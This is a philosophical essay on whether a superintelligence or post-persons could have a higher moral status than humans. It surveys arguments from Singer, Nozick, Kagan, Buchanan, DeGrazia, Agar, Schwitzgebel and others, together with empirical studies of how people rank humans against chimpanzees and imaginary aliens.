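*Some animals are more equal than others* replies to Singer on factual grounds, arguing that infants are a problem only for about the first two years, because an ordinary three-year-old reasons and talks far better than any ape. That cutoff may be slightly too early, given how well Herrmann's chimpanzees did against children of two and a half. In any case, Singer's argument requires only one human who is less intelligent than one animal, and every human is at birth.

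### Replies to the argument from marginal cases

A baby will normally grow into someone who can reason, and perhaps this potential gives it full moral status now. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that potential does not confer status early in other cases. For example, a six-year-old who will one day be president of the United States cannot yet give orders to the army. The appeal to potential also leaves out people whose severe disabilities are permanent. *Commentary on Koplin and Wilkinson* (2019) argues that whichever trait one chooses, some animal will have more of it than some human does, "even potentially". The appeal would also be little use against a superintelligence, because it gives babies only the status of human adults, whom the argument from intelligence already ranks below the machine.

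Carl Cohen, John Finnis and T. M. Scanlon have defended versions of another reply, that moral status depends on the kind of being someone is. Humans typically reason, so humans who cannot, such as infants and some people with permanent disabilities, still have the status that goes with being human. But this view judges individuals by what others can do. The philosopher James Rachels imagined a chimpanzee that learned to read and speak English and wanted to attend university. It would be strange to turn him away because other chimpanzees can't read. And if the typical intelligence of a kind sets its rank, a superintelligence could place the whole human species below its own kind. A defender who says that belonging to the human species matters in itself is no longer relying on intelligence.

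Some philosophers accept that humans have unequal status. R. G. Frey, who defended animal experiments, admitted that his reasons would also allow some experiments on humans whose quality of life was lower than the animals'. Most people find this intolerable. Someone who ranks humans by their quality of life can also hardly object if a superintelligence with a richer life ranks them lower by the same standard.

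Figdor considers it special pleading to base moral status on a capacity when animals have less of it than humans, then drop that capacity when some humans have less of it than animals. Of the three replies, only Frey's avoids this while still basing status on individual capacities. Frey does so by giving up the claim that all humans have equal moral status.

### Why people actually put humans first

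Ordinary people may rank chimpanzees below humans for reasons other than those philosophers give. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) reports six online studies of this question with 2,217 Americans. In the first, 250 people read about chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans who were equally able to suffer. Each species included individuals with lower and higher mental capacities, and the two species were equal at each level. Participants then decided who should get a medicine when there was only enough to save one life. When both had the higher capacities, 78% favoured the human. When only the chimpanzee had them, 66% still favoured the human and 13.6% favoured the chimpanzee.

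Participants may not have believed that the chimpanzees were as capable as the matching humans. The researchers excluded 41 people who had rated the chimpanzees' minds lower than the humans' minds, and the pattern was the same with or without them. A second study, with 253 participants, added chimpanzees and humans whose capacities were at or above the normal human level. Each row below averages three dilemmas.

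| Who had the greater mental capacity | Save the human | Equally right to save either | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% |
| Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| The chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Intelligence affected the ranking but was not the main reason for it. The share of people who favoured the human fell by more than 30 percentage points from the first row to the last. But fewer than a third switched to the chimpanzee in the last row, whereas most should have if intelligence were the main reason.

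Caviola and colleagues also tested whether people judge individuals by what is typical of their kind. They told some participants that the Atlans, an imaginary alien species, typically had minds as advanced as human ones, and told others that Atlans typically had basic minds. When an Atlan and a human both needed help, 55.1% of the first group favoured the human, as did 60.2% of the second, a difference that could be due to chance. The reply about kinds may still be a good argument, but it does not seem to explain these participants' choices.

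In another study, 214 people considered what a rescuer should do when an Atlan and an equally intelligent human both needed help. While 55.8% said a human rescuer should save the human, only 13.6% said an Atlan rescuer should do so. For the Atlan rescuer, 40.1% favored saving the other Atlan and 46.3% favored flipping a coin. Many people who expect a human to put humans first evidently do not expect an Atlan to do so. The Atlans were only as intelligent as humans, though, so the study does not show what people would want a more intelligent being to do.

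A later experiment included an animal more intelligent than any human. Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming Speciesist*, asked 155 adults and 152 children aged six to ten, in the United States and Spain, which of two sinking boats they would save. On the scale used, −1 means everyone saved the person and +1 means everyone saved the monkey. When the choice was between a smart person and an equally smart monkey, American adults averaged −0.62 and Spanish adults −0.60. When the monkey was smarter than any person, the averages were −0.20 and −0.09. Children favoured this monkey, averaging 0.41 and 0.45.

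The spread of the adults' answers implies that about three quarters chose a side, so they were divided rather than indifferent. The samples were small and came from two Western countries, and the children may simply have liked monkeys. Even so, the preference for humans looks weaker when the other party is far more intelligent, which is the case that matters here.

This doesn't settle whether the ranking is justified, but it suggests that many people who put humans first do not really depend on step 1, because they would favour humans anyway. They need a defence of favouring one's own species, and a superintelligence might be able to use that defence too.

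People also gave some weight to intelligence when choosing between humans. In the study with enhanced chimpanzees, 51.4% would have saved the more capable of two humans, which fits badly with Jefferson's principle. But whom to save depends on both how much each individual counts and how much each would lose by dying. The participants had read that all the individuals could suffer equally, but not that they would all lose equally by dying. Someone who saved the more capable person might have thought that both mattered equally but that the more capable one had more to lose.

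### How intelligence changes what harms a being

Intelligence can affect which interests a being has without affecting how much those interests count. For example, an adult human loses more by dying than a bird does, because death ends plans such as finishing medical training or raising a child. Singer therefore thinks that killing an adult human is usually worse than killing an animal, but that causing a human pain is no worse than causing an animal the same amount of pain.

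Steinbock doubts that Singer can treat lives and suffering so differently. She thinks that human lives are more valuable because of what humans can do, and that pain and disease stop them from doing it. Singer can agree that pain does more harm when it also interrupts someone's work or ruins their plans. But these are additional harms, and they do not imply that pain itself matters more when a human feels it.

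Greater intelligence can also make an experience less bad. A person being vaccinated knows that it will soon be over, while a wild animal caught to be vaccinated may expect to be killed. On this view, the pain and fear of research chimpanzees would count as much as a human's, but their deaths might count for less if they have fewer plans for death to cut short.

Humans would be in a similar position beside a superintelligence. If the system had no interests, its intelligence would give it no claim to weigh against human claims. If it could suffer, its pain would count equally with similar human pain. Its death could be a greater loss than a human death if it cared about finishing projects that would take a thousand years, and it might then have the better claim to the last place in a lifeboat. But a system that people could restore from a backup might lose less by being switched off than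 a human loses by dying, however intelligent it was.

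## Whether there could be a moral status above that of persons

People who rank humans above chimpanzees but not below a superintelligence usually hold the *threshold view*, on which all beings above a certain level of the relevant capacity have equal status. On the *degree view*, status keeps rising with the amount of the capacity. Many philosophers in this debate take the capacity to be something narrower than general intelligence, such as the ability to understand reasons and act on them, and they call any being that has it a *person*, whatever its species. A *post-person* would have a higher moral status than persons.

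The threshold view can look like a trick because it makes status depend on a capacity but ignores how much of that capacity each being has. John Rawls answered this worry in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) with the idea of a *range property*, which everything within a certain range has equally. For example, points inside a circle lie at different distances from its centre, but they are all equally inside it. Rawls thought that human equality was based on a property of this kind. People differ in their capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of their own good, but everyone who has these capacities to a certain minimum degree has an equal claim to justice.

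Rawls's circle shows that beings with unequal capacities can have equal status without contradiction, but not that moral status is a range property. A point's distance from the centre is as real as its being inside the circle. Anyone can also draw a smaller circle around the same centre, and the points inside it then share a further property that the rest lack. Rawls's idea therefore doesn't settle where the line is or how many lines there are.

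### An example with invented scores

Suppose that a single score measured the relevant capacity, and that a chimpanzee scored 30, a human 100 and a superintelligence 10,000. No such scale exists, but imagining one makes the views easier to compare.

On the simplest degree view, status is proportional to the score. A human would then count for about 3.3 times as much as a chimpanzee, and the superintelligence for 100 times as much as a human. Sparing it a headache would matter as much as sparing 100 humans an equally bad one. Status could also rise more slowly, for example with the logarithm of the score. The superintelligence would then count for only twice as much as a human, and a human for about 1.35 times as much as a chimpanzee.

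On both versions, humans rank below the machine, and some humans rank above others. On the proportional version, someone who scored 110 would count for 22% more than someone who scored 90, and on the logarithmic version, about 4% more.

If there is a threshold at 60, humans and the superintelligence are both above it, so the 9,900 points between them don't affect their moral status. The 70 points between humans and chimpanzees matter a great deal, because chimpanzees are below the threshold. If there were a second threshold at 1,000, humans would have a status between those of chimpanzees and the superintelligence.

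| View | Ranking | What follows for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Degree view (proportional) | Superintelligence, then humans, then chimpanzees | The machine's interests outweigh similar human interests by 100 to 1, and humans are unequal to one another |
| One threshold, at 60 | Superintelligence and humans together, then chimpanzees | Humans are the equals of the machine and of one another |
| Two thresholds, at 60 and 1,000 | Superintelligence, then humans, then chimpanzees | Humans are equal to one another but belong to a lower rank than the machine |

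People who rank humans highest must choose the middle row of the table, but the scores alone don't justify that choice. A single threshold at 20 would make chimpanzees the equals of humans, while one at 150 would put both below the line.

### Nozick's superior beings and Kagan's hierarchy

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick discussed a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It allows humans to harm an animal whenever that produces more good overall, but not to use a person in the same way. Nozick asked whether beings from another galaxy might stand to humans as people usually think humans stand to animals.

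Nozick described three possible moral statuses. A being of the highest status may not be sacrificed for any other being's sake. A being of the middle status may be sacrificed only for beings that rank above it, while one of the lowest status may also be sacrificed for its equals. Nozick asked who would have the middle status if animals had the lowest and humans the highest, and suggested that humans might have it themselves. In that case, the rule against using people forbids using them for other people but allows superior beings to use them.

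Ordinary moral experience can't show whether humans have the highest moral status or one in the middle. Nobody has met a being of higher status than humans, so whenever it has seemed wrong to sacrifice a person, those who stood to gain were other people or animals. We would expect such sacrifices to seem wrong in either case.

Nozick also imagined visitors from another planet who pass through every human stage of moral development in childhood and then fourteen more, which they can't explain to humans. They report that, once mature, they can see that it is right to sacrifice humans for the visitors' sake. Nozick did not conclude that humans should believe them, and remarked that a later stage isn't necessarily better, since it may be a decline, as senility is.

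In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues that some beings have a higher moral status than others, depending on psychological capacities such as self-awareness and the ability to make complex plans. On this view, similar interests count for more in a being with higher status, so a person counts for more than a dog, and a dog for more than a fish. Kagan calls his opponents, who recognise only one moral status, "unitarians".

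Kagan's view may imply that humans, too, should be ranked by ability. He answers that people need moral rules they can apply. They can't measure one another's minds precisely, so the rules should recognise only a few broad levels, with ordinary people all on the same one. He accepts that, on his view, there could be beings that count for more than humans. His answer also protects humans less from a superintelligence than from one another, because a superintelligence might measure minds very well, and even a coarse scale could put a score of 100 and a score of 10,000 on different levels.

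### Buchanan and DeGrazia

The debate about post-persons started with human enhancement, the use of genetic and other technologies to increase people's abilities. In 2009 Allen Buchanan argued that enhancement was unlikely to create anyone with a higher moral status than a person. He thinks persons have their status because they are accountable for reasons, meaning that they can give reasons, respond to the reasons of others, and answer for what they do. How well they do this makes no difference, so someone who became much better at it would be an enhanced person with the same status as before.

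Buchanan later argued that the capacity to respond to reasons matters so much because of how others must treat a being that has it. They must reason with it rather than manipulate it, they need a special justification for coercing it, and they may hold it responsible. He found it hard to see how a greater degree of this capacity could have equally important consequences. He accepted that a failure of imagination does not prove that a higher status is impossible, but he would not be convinced that one could exist unless someone described the higher threshold.

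DeGrazia tried to describe beings whose moral status might be higher than that of persons. In his example, by 2145 genetic modification has produced a population who typically learn ten or twelve languages and notice their own biases almost without effort. They are impartial whenever morality requires it. They judge as well in an emergency as they do when they have time to think, and they treat weakness of will as a psychological disorder. Some of them conclude that they alone deserve the strong protection humans claim for themselves, and that they may sacrifice ordinary people for the greater good. DeGrazia isn't sure whether they are right, but he thinks they would have about as much justification for this belief as humans have for ranking themselves above animals.

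Buchanan's defenders can reply that even unreliable people are accountable, whereas dogs aren't. DeGrazia thinks accountability comes in degrees. A well-trained dog can learn not to bite the family's friends, and a small child can learn not to hit other children, though neither is a full moral agent. If dogs have lower moral status than persons because they are far less accountable, then humans could have lower moral status than post-persons for the same reason.

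Buchanan denied that even the cleverest dogs respond to reasons. DeGrazia, replying in *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status* (2012), granted that Buchanan had made a "decent case". A dog that doesn't bite may simply have learned the consequences of biting. Children pose a harder problem for Buchanan because they become accountable gradually.

Buchanan also argued that if every increase in accountability raises a being's status, there are indefinitely many statuses, including among humans. If there is instead a second threshold, DeGrazia has to say where it is. DeGrazia could fairly reply that Buchanan has not located the first threshold very exactly either. But Buchanan can at least say that reasoning with a being becomes possible at the first threshold, while DeGrazia's post-persons only do better what humans already do. On Buchanan's test, a superintelligence that could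 exchange reasons with humans would have the same moral status as them.

DeGrazia tentatively prefers to give up levels of moral status. Under what he calls the Interests Model, all sentient beings have equal moral status, and people may throw a dog out of a sinking lifeboat only because it would lose less by dying than they would. If the model is right, a superintelligence would not have higher status than humans, and humans would not have higher status than chimpanzees either.

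### Agar's argument from three statuses

Nicholas Agar thinks that post-persons are possible and that humans should avoid creating them. His *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?* (2013) distinguishes strong thresholds from weak ones. Above a strong threshold, no improvement in the relevant capacity changes a being's status. Above a weak threshold, moderate improvements don't change it either, but a very large one might. Language schools use weak thresholds when they divide students into introductory, intermediate and advanced classes. Intermediate students vary widely, but one who improves enough moves up. The equality of human persons is compatible with either kind of threshold, because the differences between people may all be moderate.

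Agar also explains why nobody can say what a higher status would depend on. To really understand Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a person must be able to work through the main steps of the proof. In the same way, anyone who really understood the reasoning that made post-persons special could do it, however clumsily, and would therefore be a post-person. So humans would be unable to describe the capacity even if it existed. Agar admits that they would be equally unable to describe it if it did not exist, and he offers a separate argument that it probably does:

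1. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more.
2. These differences all occur within the range of mental capacity that humans know.
3. There is no upper limit to practical reasoning, just as there is no limit to mathematics.
4. So there is probably at least one more status somewhere above the human range.

He thinks his argument is stronger than the one for intelligent life on other planets, because it rests on three known cases instead of one.

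Three statuses are very few, and the argument still needs a reason to think that the pattern continues. A person gains legal rights at birth and full legal capacity at eighteen, but nobody infers that a third, higher legal status must follow at a later age. Michael Hauskeller objected that talk of moral status is mostly shorthand for differences in capacity that seem morally relevant. Rocks, for example, have no moral status because they can't feel or think, so nobody can hurt them. If he is right, we can learn little about whether there is another status from counting the known ones. Agar would have to identify a further capacity and explain why it matters, which he thinks humans cannot do.

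Agar therefore relies on deference. He accepts that 0.999… equals 1, although it seems absurd to him, because better mathematicians say so. He thinks humans should likewise trust sincere beings who reason better about morality, and that such beings would probably find that they had a higher status. But a student can check many of the mathematicians' other results. The mathematicians also gain nothing if she believes that 0.999… equals 1, whereas post-persons would gain a great deal if humans believed they had a higher status.

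Agar's case against creating post-persons applies even if they would behave well. It starts from Jeff McMahan's point that even persons are not absolutely inviolable. In a supreme emergency, it might be right to sacrifice a few power-plant workers to stop a reactor from destroying a town. If protection against sacrifice comes in degrees, post-persons could have more of it than humans, who would then be the first candidates for sacrifice.

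Such emergencies are rare. Agar worries more about "supreme opportunities", in which sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit. Humans do not allow lethal medical experiments on people, however useful the results would be, but they allow them on rhesus monkeys. People would keep this protection after post-persons arrived if they have it because they can reason, but would lose it if they have it only because nobody has a higher status. Agar thinks the second explanation is more likely, since humans already find it acceptable to sacrifice beings of lower status for those of higher status. He suggests that post-persons might find humans useful for studying post-person diseases because the two would be related, just as medical researchers valued chimpanzees because they are related to humans.

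He does not expect humans to get much in return. If monkeys had helped researchers find a treatment for Parkinson's disease, nobody would give it to a monkey ahead of a human patient for that reason. But if experiments on monkeys are wrong, they don't support the idea that post-persons may experiment on humans.

### Losing immunity to permissible harm

In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) agrees with Agar that post-persons are possible but not that creating them would be wrong. He calls the harm Agar fears a "meta-harm" because it consists in becoming more liable to permissible harm, so someone could suffer it without ever being experimented on.

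Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, gives a milder example. Adults run political institutions that are too complicated for children and for some people with cognitive disabilities, and most people think adults have the right to do so. Beings with far greater abilities might have a similar right to set up institutions that ordinary humans could not take part in. Humans would lose their political influence and might have no just complaint about it.

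Douglas's main reply to Agar is that humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat humans. Monkeys may well be worse off because humans exist, but the proper comparison is with a world in which humans treated monkeys only as morality allows, which might include compensating them for any harm. Monkeys might not be worse off in that world than in one without humans.

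Douglas adds that the harm to humans could be outweighed even if they got no compensation. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to create persons in a world full of animals. Persons would make life worse for the animals but would often have rich and fulfilling lives, and it isn't clear that creating them would be wrong. The same might be true of post-persons. This is a reasonable defence of whoever creates post-persons, but it does not help the humans, who are in the position of the animals.

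He also argues that post-persons need not make the distribution of immunity worse, even if ordinary humans lost some of theirs. People already have much more immunity than mice, and few people think this unfair. Anyone who justifies that inequality by the difference in capacities can hardly object to a further inequality with the same basis.

Douglas also does not think that DeGrazia's Interests Model would protect humans from having lower priority than post-persons. Even with equal status, post-persons might have more interests than humans, and stronger ones, so doctors could have reason to treat them first. Even if the model did protect humans, that would not be evidence that it was correct, because humans' preference not to be outranked has no bearing on whether they would be.

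DeGrazia argues that those who base full moral status on personhood and rank persons above animals should accept that a higher status is possible. Terrill (2022), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons*, goes further and argues that their own principles commit them to grant post-persons that higher status. If full moral status is the highest there is, and post-persons rank above humans, then post-persons have full status and humans have only partial status, as animals do. The belief that humans ever had full status would then have been a convenient fiction.

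Terrill's argument depends heavily on his definition of "post-persons" as enhanced beings that have a higher status than humans. Buchanan could accept that any post-persons would have this status and still deny that enhancement would produce any. Terrill anticipates this objection and replies that respecting greater capacities requires giving the beings who have them a higher status. To deny post-persons that status, he says, would be like treating a brilliant mathematician as if she didn't know basic arithmetic. But people can recognise that she is brilliant without giving her a stronger right to life than anyone else.

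Terrill must also claim that human capacities would become "rudimentary" once more sophisticated ones existed. But humans would reason exactly as well as before, as the philosopher Ron Sandler points out in the National Humanities Center's *Enhancing Moral Status?* (2011). If status depends on a being's own capacities and relationships, others cannot lower it by becoming more capable.

A commenter asked Sandler to imagine that scientists gave most chickens the abilities of a chimpanzee. The ordinary chickens would keep their status but might come last whenever food was short. Sandler agreed that their treatment could get worse. He compared this to a growing population, in which each person's fair share shrinks though nobody's status falls. Humans could likewise keep their current status and still be treated worse.

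### Schwitzgebel's three routes to superhuman standing

Schwitzgebel's essay *Superhuman Moral Standing* considers how an AI or an enhanced human might come to matter more than ordinary humans do. The simplest way would be to have much more of something that already matters, such as pleasure, rationality, or the capacity to flourish in friendship, work and play. Schwitzgebel's egalitarian reply is that people do not give more moral consideration to someone who feels more joy and more misery than an even-tempered neighbour, or to better reasoners or more productive workers. It is therefore plausible that everyone who reaches some good-enough level has equal status.

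There are two ways around the reply. A being might have so much more of the capacity that it differed from humans in kind. Or its status might formally equal a human's, but with so much more at stake that its interests usually came first. Comparisons between humans also can't settle what to say about very large differences. One person may feel twice as much as another, but Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, imagines an AI capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human. He leaves open whether humans should put such a being's interests ahead of their own or treat it as an equal.

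A superhuman being might instead have some capacity relevant to moral status that humans lack entirely and can't imagine. Sea turtles can feel pleasure and pain but can't follow ethical norms or conceive of doing so, and humans may be in the same position with respect to some other capacity. Philosophers who think moral status depends on only one thing, such as pleasure, can dismiss this possibility, but those who think it depends on several things have no clear reason to believe that humans have them all.

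Buchanan's threshold does not exclude this possibility, because the new capacity need not be greater accountability. But the possibility would be hard to use in an argument, because a superintelligence that claimed to have the capacity could not show humans what it was, and they could not tell an honest claim from an invented one.

Schwitzgebel's remaining route depends on how persons are counted, rather than on greater or new capacities. Equality of persons means that each counts for one, but it may be unclear how many persons an AI is. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI that is a single individual on Monday, makes a thousand copies of itself on Tuesday, and merges them again on Wednesday with all their memories. On Thursday it divides again, and 200 of the copies go on to lead separate lives. Giving each copy a vote would let the AI win elections by dividing at the right moment, but a single shared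 vote would give the copies that wanted independent lives almost no say. Schwitzgebel suggests that people might have to count such a being as one for some purposes and give it more weight for others. A superintelligence could then have a partly superhuman standing even if every person had equal status.

### The chimpanzee just below the line

A single threshold at the human level suits humans well. It excludes chimpanzees, includes nearly every adult human, and has no further threshold above it. Sarah Chan, whom Terrill quotes, calls the assumption that all persons are equal a political "comfort blanket". The threshold's convenience gives humans a reason to examine it closely, but does not prove that it is in the wrong place.

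An exceptional chimpanzee might score 59 on the invented scale and a human 61. Because the threshold is 60, researchers may experiment on the chimpanzee but not on the human, though only two points separate them. The superintelligence scores 9,939 points higher than this human but has the same moral status.

Laws often draw sharp lines, such as a minimum voting age of eighteen. Legislatures choose these lines for convenience and could have set the voting age differently. If the line around full moral status were also drawn for convenience, a superintelligence might find it more convenient to draw the line elsewhere.

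Buchanan has a better answer. He draws the line where it becomes possible to reason with a being. This threshold is principled because it marks a real difference, but it also means that humans cannot decide for themselves which animals are above it. Chimpanzees can track what others see, and Bruno managed to ask for his freedom, but so far there is little evidence that chimpanzees give one another reasons or ask for them. If researchers found such evidence, those chimpanzees would be persons under Buchanan's principle.

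Sandler considers a laboratory where enhancement gives some chimpanzees the autonomy and practical rationality of an adult human. These chimpanzees would gain the rights that humans have on the same basis, including the right to refuse to take part in experiments, so the researchers would need their consent to continue. Applying the single threshold as a principle means accepting this result. A defender who raised the threshold to exclude the chimpanzees would be protecting the human species instead.

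Another principled reason for ignoring differences above the line comes from Ian Carter's *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011). Carter argues that respecting people involves treating them as "opaque", which means declining to look inside them and grade their abilities. On this view, a superintelligence that respected humans would not compare their minds with its own. But deciding who is entitled to this respect in the first place requires looking at the abilities of beings near the line, including the chimpanzee who scores 59.

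Defenders of equality among persons could avoid the sudden jump by saying that status rises gradually up to a score of 60 and then levels off. The exceptional chimpanzee would then have almost the same status as a human, and an ordinary chimpanzee with a score of 30 would have half a human's status. Humans would still be the equals of the superintelligence, though they would have to treat chimpanzees much better than they do now. But a superintelligence could accept a similar view on which status levels off at 1,000, which would give humans a tenth of its status. To answer this argument, humans would have to explain what becomes possible at 60, as Buchanan tries to do, and why nothing of comparable importance becomes possible at higher scores.

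## Whether consciousness would secure human standing

Humans could have a claim on a superintelligence even if they lost every argument about rank. They can suffer, and that remains true however far above them the machine is. In steps, the argument from sentience runs:

1. Any being that can suffer has moral standing.
2. Humans can suffer.
3. So humans have moral standing.
4. A being's moral standing gives every moral agent a reason to count its interests.
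5. So a superintelligence that is a moral agent, and reasons correctly about morality, will count human interests.

Jeremy Bentham gave the best-known statement of premise 1 in a footnote to *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He wrote that the French had already seen that skin colour is no reason to abandon a man to a tormentor, and he hoped people would one day see that the number of an animal's legs is no better reason. For Bentham, the question was "not, Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?"

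In the same footnote, Bentham accepted killing animals for food. He thought death at human hands was usually quicker and less painful than death in nature, and that animals do not dread it long beforehand. Humans do dread death, but a superintelligence that killed everyone painlessly and without warning would cause no dread. An objection to such killing would have to appeal to what humans lose by dying.

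Singer argues in *All Animals Are Equal* that a being must be able to suffer or enjoy things to have interests. *Beyond humans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to an imaginary human who has no experiences. Kicking such a person might shock the person's family or harm the kicker's character, but it would not be bad for the person kicked.

Singer's claim that only sentient beings have interests is controversial, but human moral standing does not depend on it. Even if some unfeeling beings mattered too, humans would still matter because they can suffer.

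The argument therefore gives humans some moral standing however large the gap in intelligence, because a toothache hurts just as much whether or not a more intelligent being exists. It also covers newborn babies and people with advanced dementia. But it does not give humans full moral status. Chickens can presumably suffer too, so a superintelligence could accept every step of the argument and still give humans no more protection than people give chickens.

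### What a machine without feelings could know about pain

In *Don't mistake chatbot intelligence for consciousness*, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that a superintelligence could be "experientially empty". *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (Elamrani, 2025) explains how this might be possible by separating phenomenal consciousness (what an experience feels like) from functional consciousness (the information processing that goes with it). A robot could detect damage to its arm, treat it as urgent, protect the arm and report the problem, all without feeling anything.

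A superintelligence that felt nothing could still know which nerves carry human pain, what people say about it and how much they would pay to avoid it. But this knowledge might give it no reason to avoid hurting people. Humans believe that pain is bad largely because they know what it is like. The machine might regard that belief as an outsider regards a religion's dietary rules, as something that explains how people behave but has no authority over anyone else.

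The machine might even doubt that humans feel anything. Schneider thinks today's chatbots talk about their inner lives because they absorbed how people talk about theirs. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, makes a similar point about Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026). He thinks Claude's expressions of uncertainty about its moral status are no evidence of anything, because Anthropic trained it on a document that describes that status as uncertain. A sceptical machine could likewise attribute human complaints of pain to evolution and upbringing.

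Humans have a good reply to an AI that doubts they are conscious. Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner designed a test for machine consciousness, which checks whether a machine grasps inner experience without having been taught about it. The test doesn't work on language models, because they have learned from vast amounts of human writing about the mind. But humanity as a whole would pass, because humans had nobody to copy when they began to talk about their experiences. The AI could still insist that evolution produced this talk without any feeling behind it, and no test would force it to give up that view.

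Vinding thinks that an unconscious machine would not be a superintelligence. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires general wisdom, and Vinding argues that nobody can be wise about ethics without knowing what suffering is like. An unconscious machine could not make an informed judgement about whether relieving extreme suffering matters more than making happy people happier. It also could not make first-hand observations in the science of consciousness, because it would have no experiences to report.

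If Vinding is right, anything that deserves the name "superintelligence" has some conscious experience. But this should give humans little reassurance, because a machine with no understanding of suffering could still outdo them at engineering, war and persuasion, and it would be just as dangerous even if it didn't qualify as a superintelligence.

Vinding may also overstate how much first-hand experience a moral judge needs. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues asked twelve of them to rate other people's pain. Their ratings were about the same as a comparison group's when they could see a face, but lower when they had only a description of the injury or a film in which the victim showed no reaction. These patients had felt grief and fear, so they knew far more about suffering than an unfeeling machine would, but they had still learned a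 good deal from others about a kind of pain they had never felt.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is more hopeful because he expects the AI to be sentient. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans. He reasoned that people model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves because that is the most efficient way. He thought that human empathy for animals might be a by-product of this, and that a sentient AI might come to care about humans in the same way.

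For this to work, the AI would have to be sentient, not merely conscious. According to Asianet Newsable's *Can AI Become Conscious Without Us Knowing?*, the Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland thinks a conscious AI created by accident would probably neither suffer nor enjoy anything. It could not learn from its own experience what is bad about pain. An AI with feelings unlike human ones could also misjudge people. For example, if it did not mind being switched off and restarted, it might not understand why people fear death.

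Sharing a capacity for pain also does not guarantee that one being will recognise it in another. Until the 1980s, doctors regularly operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic because they believed babies could not feel pain. The philosopher William MacAskill and Lucius Caviola, who led the Atlan studies, recall this in a 2026 essay for the *Guardian*, published in Spanish by elDiarioAR as *¿Podría la IA tener conciencia?* The babies could not describe what they felt, and doctors found it convenient to assume they felt no pain.

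Patel also objected that if an AI cared about all sentient life, and most sentient beings were eventually AIs, humans would be a tiny part of what it cared about. Sutskever accepted that caring about sentient life might therefore not be the best goal to give an AI.

### How much human interests would weigh

Nozick described an extreme version of this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he imagined "utility monsters" that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Schwitzgebel's post *How robots and monsters might break* (2015) describes a monster that gets vastly more pleasure from cookies than humans do. Anyone who wanted to maximise total pleasure would have to give it every cookie.

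Nozick meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that people should always do whatever produces the most well-being overall. The monster is also a problem for humans who rely on equal consideration of interests. Even though its pleasure counts no more than the same amount of theirs, its interests outweigh theirs because it has so much more at stake.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that AI could make possible "super-beneficiaries", minds that are superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being. Engineers could copy a digital mind in minutes. They could also run it much faster than a brain, so that it lived through years of experience in a month, or design it to feel pleasures more intense than any human's. Digital minds could therefore have very strong claims on resources because of their number, how much each could benefit,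 or both.

Suppose that 8 billion humans share the world with 80 billion digital minds, and that each digital mind has ten times as much well-being at stake as a human. Humans would then have about 1% of the total well-being at stake (8 billion out of 808 billion, counting each human as 1).

Suppose, for example, that a power shortage forces a planner to cut off either all the humans or all the digital minds. Cutting off the humans for an hour would do as much harm as cutting off the digital minds for 36 seconds. A planner who added up well-being would therefore leave every human without power for an hour to spare the digital minds a one-minute outage. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

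| Digital minds | Weight of each | Human share of the total | Digital power cut as bad as one hour for all humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 10 | 1.0% | 36 seconds |
| 80 billion | 1 | 9.1% | 6 minutes |
| 8 trillion | 1 | 0.1% | 3.6 seconds |

Even a share of 0.1% would make it wrong to hurt humans for no reason. It would protect them whenever the digital minds would lose almost nothing by leaving them alone, but seldom in a real conflict.

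Many philosophers reject adding up gains and losses in this way. T. M. Scanlon gives the example of Jones, a technician trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match with a huge audience. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many people are watching, because no viewer stands to lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering. By the same reasoning, humans should not have to die so that trillions of digital minds can each be slightly happier.

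Comparing individuals' complaints one at a time helps humans only when digital minds outnumber them. If each digital mind had ten times as much to lose as each human, its complaint would be stronger than any one human's.

Rights would protect humans better. Nozick thought people have rights that nobody may violate just to increase total welfare, and such rights would forbid killing humans to please a utility monster. But humans who claim these rights as persons rely on more than sentience and must again defend a threshold. A right not to be killed also doesn't include a right to a share of new resources, so a superintelligence could respect it and still leave humans very poor.

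Another reply is that every individual should have the same weight, however much it can feel. The second row of the table shows that this would help, but the third shows that sheer numbers could cancel the benefit. *Moral value for sentient animals?* makes the same point with ants. There are about 20 quadrillion of them, or 2.5 million for each human, so equal weight for every individual would make human interests negligible. Someone who gives ants less weight on the grounds that they feel much less than humans, if they feel anything, can hardly refuse to give more weight to a being that feels much more than a human.

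It is also unclear whether anyone could measure these weights. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay *The stakes of AI moral status* points out that the problem of comparing well-being between individuals has been unsolved for as long as utilitarianism has existed, and that artificial minds make it harder. People assume that a burn hurts two humans about equally because their nerves and reactions are similar, but they could not assume this of a digital mind. According to the University of Cambridge, McClelland thinks that even a valid test for whether an AI is conscious will remain out of reach for the foreseeable future.

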